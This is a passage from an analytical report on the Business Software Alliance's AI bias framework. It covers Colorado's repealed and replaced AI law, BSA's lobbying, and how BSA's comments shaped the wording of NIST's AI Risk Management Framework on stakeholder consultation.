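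The act never took effect. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge continued, as Scace explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). Legislators began considering a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, according to Digital Policy Alert, and passed it on 12 May. Polis signed it two days later. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

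BSA opposed the replacement bill. In *CO AI Law Revisions Raise Significant Concerns*, published on 4 May 2026, it said the bill would broaden the law's scope, disrupt existing contracts and make developers liable for decisions "outside of their control". BSA preferred a law that required companies to identify risks, carry out "robust assessments" and act promptly on problems.

### What the 2026 law changed

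The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the requirements for impact assessments and risk management programmes, the general duty of reasonable care and the references to the NIST AI RMF. Developers must still document their systems for deployers, and deployers must tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them. If the outcome is adverse, deployers must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They must also tell people how to correct wrong data and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

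Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can take them to court. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time position. That funding does little to address CDT's concern about staffing.

Developer liability moved in the opposite direction. The law provides that both developers and deployers may be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws when an automated tool influences a decision, and it requires fault to be divided in proportion to each party's responsibility. A developer is liable only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, marketed or contracted for. The law creates no new right to sue but leaves existing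 rights in place.

It also voids contract terms that shift one party's liability for its own discrimination to the other, so a vendor can no longer make its customers pay for the vendor's share of the fault. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says AI vendor contracts need immediate review as a result, which supports BSA's warning about disruption.

BSA was also partly right about scope. The new law covers technology that uses personal data and computation to help make decisions, whether or not it is AI, but it drops legal services and exempts many health-care decisions.

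The complaint about control is weaker, at least against the final text. With the hypothetical hiring tool, a court could assign more of the blame to the employer, who chose to interview only the top 20. But the vendor built the ranking, and the BSA Framework itself makes the developer of such a tool mainly responsible for managing its risks. BSA commented eight days before the bill passed, so it may have been objecting to harsher wording.

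Connecticut has also moved away from a general duty to carry out impact assessments. Its governor signed a new AI law on 29 May 2026, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026). For hiring tools, the summary lists notices to applicants and information from developers to employers, but no impact assessments.

### Support for regulation, or protection from it?

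BSA's lobbying is good evidence that it wanted binding rules. It asked Congress for them when it could have relied on a voluntary document, and it supported the main duties in Colorado's first bill while another trade group tried to stop the bill. Two years later it objected to a replacement that removed the annual assessments. A group that wanted the fewest possible duties would have had reason to welcome that repeal.

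But the kind of law BSA favors would also protect its members from outside checks and legal challenges. BSA has opposed compulsory audits, publication of assessments, reports of discrimination to the authorities, and Colorado's new developer liability, and it has praised the absence of private lawsuits. Companies would have to look for bias and record what they found, but the people affected would have little way to check the work or challenge it in court.

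BSA's opposition to Colorado's 2026 law fits this explanation too. The state's first act required deployers, who are usually customers of BSA's members, to do the annual assessments. The 2026 law removed that requirement and made it harder for vendors to pass on their own liability, so BSA's members had a financial reason to prefer the first act.

The two explanations are compatible, and the record supports both. BSA's requests to the NTIA went further than Colorado's act in one respect, because they would have required developers to carry out assessments as well. BSA's main argument against outside audits in 2023 was that the standards were immature, so the clearest test of its motives would be whether it accepts audits once the standards mature.

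## How is the framework related to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency that develops standards and measurement methods. In 2020 Congress told it to write guidance on managing the risks of AI, and in January 2023 it published the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The framework is voluntary, and organisations of any size in any sector can use it. BSA had published its own framework 19 months earlier, and it commented in every round of NIST's drafting.

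### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each contains numbered outcomes, such as Govern 5.1 or Measure 1.3.

To *govern*, the hypothetical bank with the loan tool would set policies on AI, train its staff, keep an inventory of its AI systems and make its executives responsible for the risks. To *map*, it would document the tool's purpose, limits and likely effects on people, then decide whether to go ahead. To *measure*, it would test the tool before launch and regularly afterwards. To *manage*, it would rank the risks it had found, decide whether to reduce, avoid or accept each one, and keep monitoring the tool in use.

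NIST says these outcomes are not a checklist. Organisations may choose only some of them and, once governance is in place, may take the functions in any order. Avanade (2022), a technology consultancy that sent NIST an annotated copy of the second draft, called this "a bit odd" and suggested recommending an order that organisations could adjust. NIST kept the freedom to choose in version 1.0, though it says most users would start with mapping after governance.

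### How NIST treats bias

Fairness is one of seven characteristics that NIST looks for in a trustworthy system. The others are validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, and privacy.

In the second draft, NIST described three kinds of bias, none of which requires intent to discriminate. Systemic bias comes from society and from how organisations work. Computational bias arises in data and algorithms, often because a sample is unrepresentative. Human bias affects how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information.

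Most of BSA's eight sources of bias fit NIST's first two categories, systemic and computational. Historical bias, for example, is largely systemic, and sampling bias is computational. BSA has no close match for the third category, human-cognitive bias. Suppose a loan officer overrules low scores for applicants who remind him of himself but accepts the low scores of everyone else. The bank would not find that bias by testing the scoring tool alone. BSA comes closest to addressing this problem when it advises deployers to train users to evaluate a system's output.

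NIST also warned in the draft that a system with balanced predictions may still be unfair, for instance if people with disabilities cannot use it. A fairness metric would miss this because the bank can calculate it only from the applications it receives.

NIST's main work on the subject is Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. A draft came out in June 2021, the same month as the BSA Framework. BSA later quoted the final version to NIST because it describes impact assessments as a way to "frame the risks of each algorithm or deployment".

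### Breadth and detail

The two frameworks share a method. Both start with governance, follow a system through its whole life and leave the organisation to decide how much risk it will accept. They differ in scope and detail:

| | NIST AI RMF 1.0 | BSA Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Many, including safety, security, privacy and environmental impact | Bias only |
| Training data | Document how data were collected and selected, including whether they are representative and suitable | Also keep records that allow the data to be recreated, and check for past discrimination and poor labelling |
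| Features | No separate outcome | Look for proxies and explain any feature that correlates with a sensitive trait |
| Testing for bias | Evaluate "fairness and bias" and document the results | Choose fairness metrics at the start, explain the choice and compare results across groups |

A bank that used only the NIST core would know that it had to test for bias but not how, though it could find more help in NIST's Playbook, a separate online collection of suggested actions. If the same bank used only the BSA Framework, it would have a fairly complete plan for bias but none for an attacker who stole its applicants' data.

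But NIST's general wording covers one problem that BSA's more specific test for features misses. Map 2.3 includes "construct validation", which means checking that a measurement captures what it is supposed to. That check could have exposed the fault in the hospital algorithm, which used the cost of care as a proxy for the need for care.

### BSA's part in the drafting

BSA answered NIST's first request for information by filing its entire framework. NIST then published a concept paper, a short outline of what it planned to write, and BSA (2022) replied in January with four recommendations. It wanted NIST to:

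- have organisations examine a system's technical make-up, including its target variable;
- add a category on impact assessments to the govern function;
- show with hypothetical examples how the framework would deal with particular risks;
- offer criteria for judging whether a particular use was high-risk.

NIST released the initial draft of its framework in March 2022. The following month, BSA sent a letter, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), with a chart comparing the draft to the BSA Framework step by step. BSA coloured each step green if NIST had something comparable, yellow if NIST's version needed more detail and red if NIST had no equivalent.

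BSA reported "a high degree of overlap" in the letter, but it also used the chart to ask for many additions. It wanted more on where data come from, how people label them and how developers choose features. It also noted, next to four practices for rebalancing and labelling data, that the draft had no specific recommendations for reducing risks.

The letter also made a good criticism of NIST's initial draft, which built the assessment around characteristics of the system, such as accuracy and reliability. BSA worried that organisations might therefore examine systems "in isolation from their impact on people", and it recommended impact assessments to prevent this. The hospital algorithm, which was accurate about costs, is an example of the risk.

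The second draft of NIST's framework, published in August 2022, has wording close to one of BSA's suggestions. The initial draft had a category for identifying "risks and harms". BSA wanted the heading to read "Impacts on Individuals, Groups, and Society", so that organisations would count benefits too. In the second draft, the category covers "impacts to individuals, groups, communities, organizations, and society". Avanade questioned this kind of change because most risk managers do not treat good outcomes as risks, and asked NIST to explain the approach.

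BSA made five requests about the second draft in BSA's *Comments on NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 28 September:

- more guidance on impact assessments;
- recognition that developers and deployers have different roles;
- guidance for companies that customise another firm's software or use it in unintended ways;
- a clarification that "external stakeholders" can include a company's own staff, and that the need to consult people outside the company depends on the risk;
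- new sentences stating that deployers are responsible for "contextual decisions" about how a system is used.

The last request would have helped the many vendors among BSA's members. It also reflects a limit on what a vendor can know. The maker of the hypothetical hiring tool, for example, may not know where an employer sets its cut-off.

### What changed in the final text

The fourth request is the best test of BSA's influence, because BSA proposed exact wording for two passages and described the change it wanted in another:

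| Passage | Second draft | BSA's request | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern 5.1 | "external stakeholder feedback" | "feedback from stakeholders external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system" | "feedback from those external to the team that developed or deployed the AI system" |
| Introduction to map | "engagement with external stakeholders" | Engagement "may vary in necessity based on the risk level of a particular AI system" | Engagement "may vary based on the risk level of a particular AI system" |
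| Measure 1.3 | External stakeholders and affected communities "are consulted" | The need to consult them should vary with the system's risk | They are consulted "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance" |

The match in the introduction to the map function goes further than the table shows. BSA gave the make-up of the internal team as a second reason why engagement might vary. Version 1.0 also lists this reason second, then adds a third, the organisation's own policies.

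These edits change what an organisation has to do to achieve the outcomes. An ordinary reader would take "external stakeholders" to mean people outside the company. Under the final wording of Govern 5.1, the bank could collect feedback on its loan tool from its own complaints department, which did not build or deploy the tool, and never speak to a borrower. The introduction to the map function still mentions end users and "potentially impacted communities", and Measure 1.3 mentions affected communities, but the bank decides how far to consult them.

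NIST gave companies more freedom on Measure 1.3 than BSA had requested. BSA wanted consultation to depend on the system's risk, but NIST made it depend on the organisation's risk tolerance. A bank with a high tolerance could therefore justify consulting few people even about a high-risk tool.

The NIST AI RMF is voluntary, so nobody had to follow either version. Its wording matters more when a law refers to it, as Colorado's first AI act did.

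### Did BSA cause the changes?

The shared phrase in Govern 5.1 is 11 words long and appears nowhere in the second draft's lists of outcomes, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. NIST also seems to have taken wording from other letters. Microsoft (2022), a BSA member, proposed that executives take "responsibility for decisions about risks associated with AI system development and deployment". Govern 2.3 in version 1.0 is Microsoft's full sentence, word for word. Microsoft also asked for an outcome on keeping an inventory of AI systems, which version 1.0 also includes.

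But matching words do not prove that BSA persuaded NIST. NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* lists about 75 commenters, and NIST also held workshops and many small meetings, so somebody else may have proposed the same phrase. Four of the technology companies and trade groups most likely to share BSA's view did not raise the issue of external stakeholders in their letters, though: Microsoft, Workday (2022), Amazon Web Services and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI).

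NIST also weakened other passages on outside involvement that BSA had not mentioned in its September letter. For version 1.0, it removed the words "internal and external personnel" from the second draft's description of the diverse team that informs decisions. It also changed the statement that independent review "improves" testing to say that it "can improve" it. NIST may therefore have wanted more flexible language anyway and found BSA's wording convenient.

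BSA's influence on how NIST treats the division of work between developers and deployers is harder to isolate, because Microsoft, Workday, Amazon Web Services and ITI also asked NIST to say more about the different roles or responsibilities of developers and deployers. BSA complained that NIST seemed to assume an organisation would have "full visibility into and control over" a system throughout its life. In version 1.0, NIST acknowledges that those in charge of one part often lack "full visibility or control" over the others. NIST also mentions risks from using systems "beyond intended use", which BSA, Workday and ITI had raised in some form.

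Universities also commented, including UC Berkeley, which wanted organisations to measure all "identified risks" and not only the "most significant" ones. NIST partly adopted this suggestion in version 1.0, where organisations choose measures for the risks they have mapped, "starting with the most significant".

### The opposite request

In *Call for Comments AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that the second draft of NIST's framework gave affected communities only a "consultative" role, and asked NIST to treat them as "key decision-makers". The ACLU also wanted people to be able to opt out of data collection or automated evaluation without penalty, correct wrong information, and contest decisions. It asked for more guidance on whether to build a system at all, including advice on alternatives that do not use AI.

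The ACLU and BSA commented on different sentences, but both addressed how much say outsiders should have. On Measure 1.3, NIST moved towards BSA's position. Affected communities are still only consulted, and now only as the organisation's risk tolerance requires.

A practical argument for BSA's position is that a company may run hundreds of AI features, and a public consultation on some of them, such as BSA's example of spam filters, would waste everyone's time. That supports consulting fewer people about low-risk systems, but it doesn't explain why a company should be able to count its own staff as outside voices on a system that decides who gets a loan. BSA could reply, often correctly, that colleagues from another department know more about the tool's effects than its developers do, but they still work for the company that profits from it.

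### What BSA did not get

Several of BSA's requests left no trace in the outcomes NIST lists under govern. BSA wanted a category on impact assessments there, and Microsoft separately proposed an outcome requiring one for "relevant AI systems". NIST mentions processes to assess potential impacts in its description of the function, but it added neither. BSA had also asked for:

- clear routes for staff to escalate problems;
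- several layers of independent review;
- a go/no-go decision by executives on high-risk systems.

Version 1.0 does include an initial go/no-go decision after mapping, but does not reserve it for executives.

NIST also kept its outcomes general. BSA had asked it to explain "suitability" in the outcome on data and to mention labelling there. In version 1.0, "suitability" is still in brackets and unexplained, and the outcome doesn't mention labelling.

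Most of these additions would have made the NIST AI RMF more demanding, so it would be unfair to accuse BSA of trying only to weaken it. But the closest textual matches are on consultation, where companies gained flexibility, and many of the requests that would have given companies more work failed.

### The 2023 crosswalk

BSA called its April 2022 chart an "initial attempt" at a crosswalk. In April 2023, three months after NIST published version 1.0 of its framework, BSA released a crosswalk between that version and its own framework. NIST lists the crosswalk among its resources but says that listing is not endorsement.

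A crosswalk saves work for a company that uses both frameworks. The bank could use the bias tests from its BSA assessment as evidence for Measure 2.11, NIST's outcome on fairness and bias. It would still need to deal with security and privacy separately. Neither framework sets a threshold for acceptable bias, so matching their provisions cannot show that the loan tool is fair.

### The revision

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March slide deck, lists the revision among the agency's tasks under the plan. In August 2026 NIST still described the new version as "in progress" on its website.

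The most obvious target is Govern 3, which gives priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". Another is Map 1.2, under which teams should "reflect demographic diversity". Measure 2.11 uses none of the terms named in the plan, so NIST could follow the instruction and still ask organisations to test for bias. It is uncertain how broadly NIST will read the instruction.

The revision would remove some of the overlap between the two frameworks. In its 2022 chart, BSA matched its advice on diverse teams and feedback to NIST's passages on diversity four times. BSA could keep that advice if NIST deleted those passages, but it would need to revise any part of the chart that relies on them.

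Deleting the passages on diverse teams would also weaken the case for letting companies consult fewer outsiders. BSA had argued that the need for outside views depends partly on the internal team's diversity and expertise. If NIST made that change but kept the flexible wording on consultation, a company could follow the new version with a team of people from similar backgrounds and feedback only from their colleagues.
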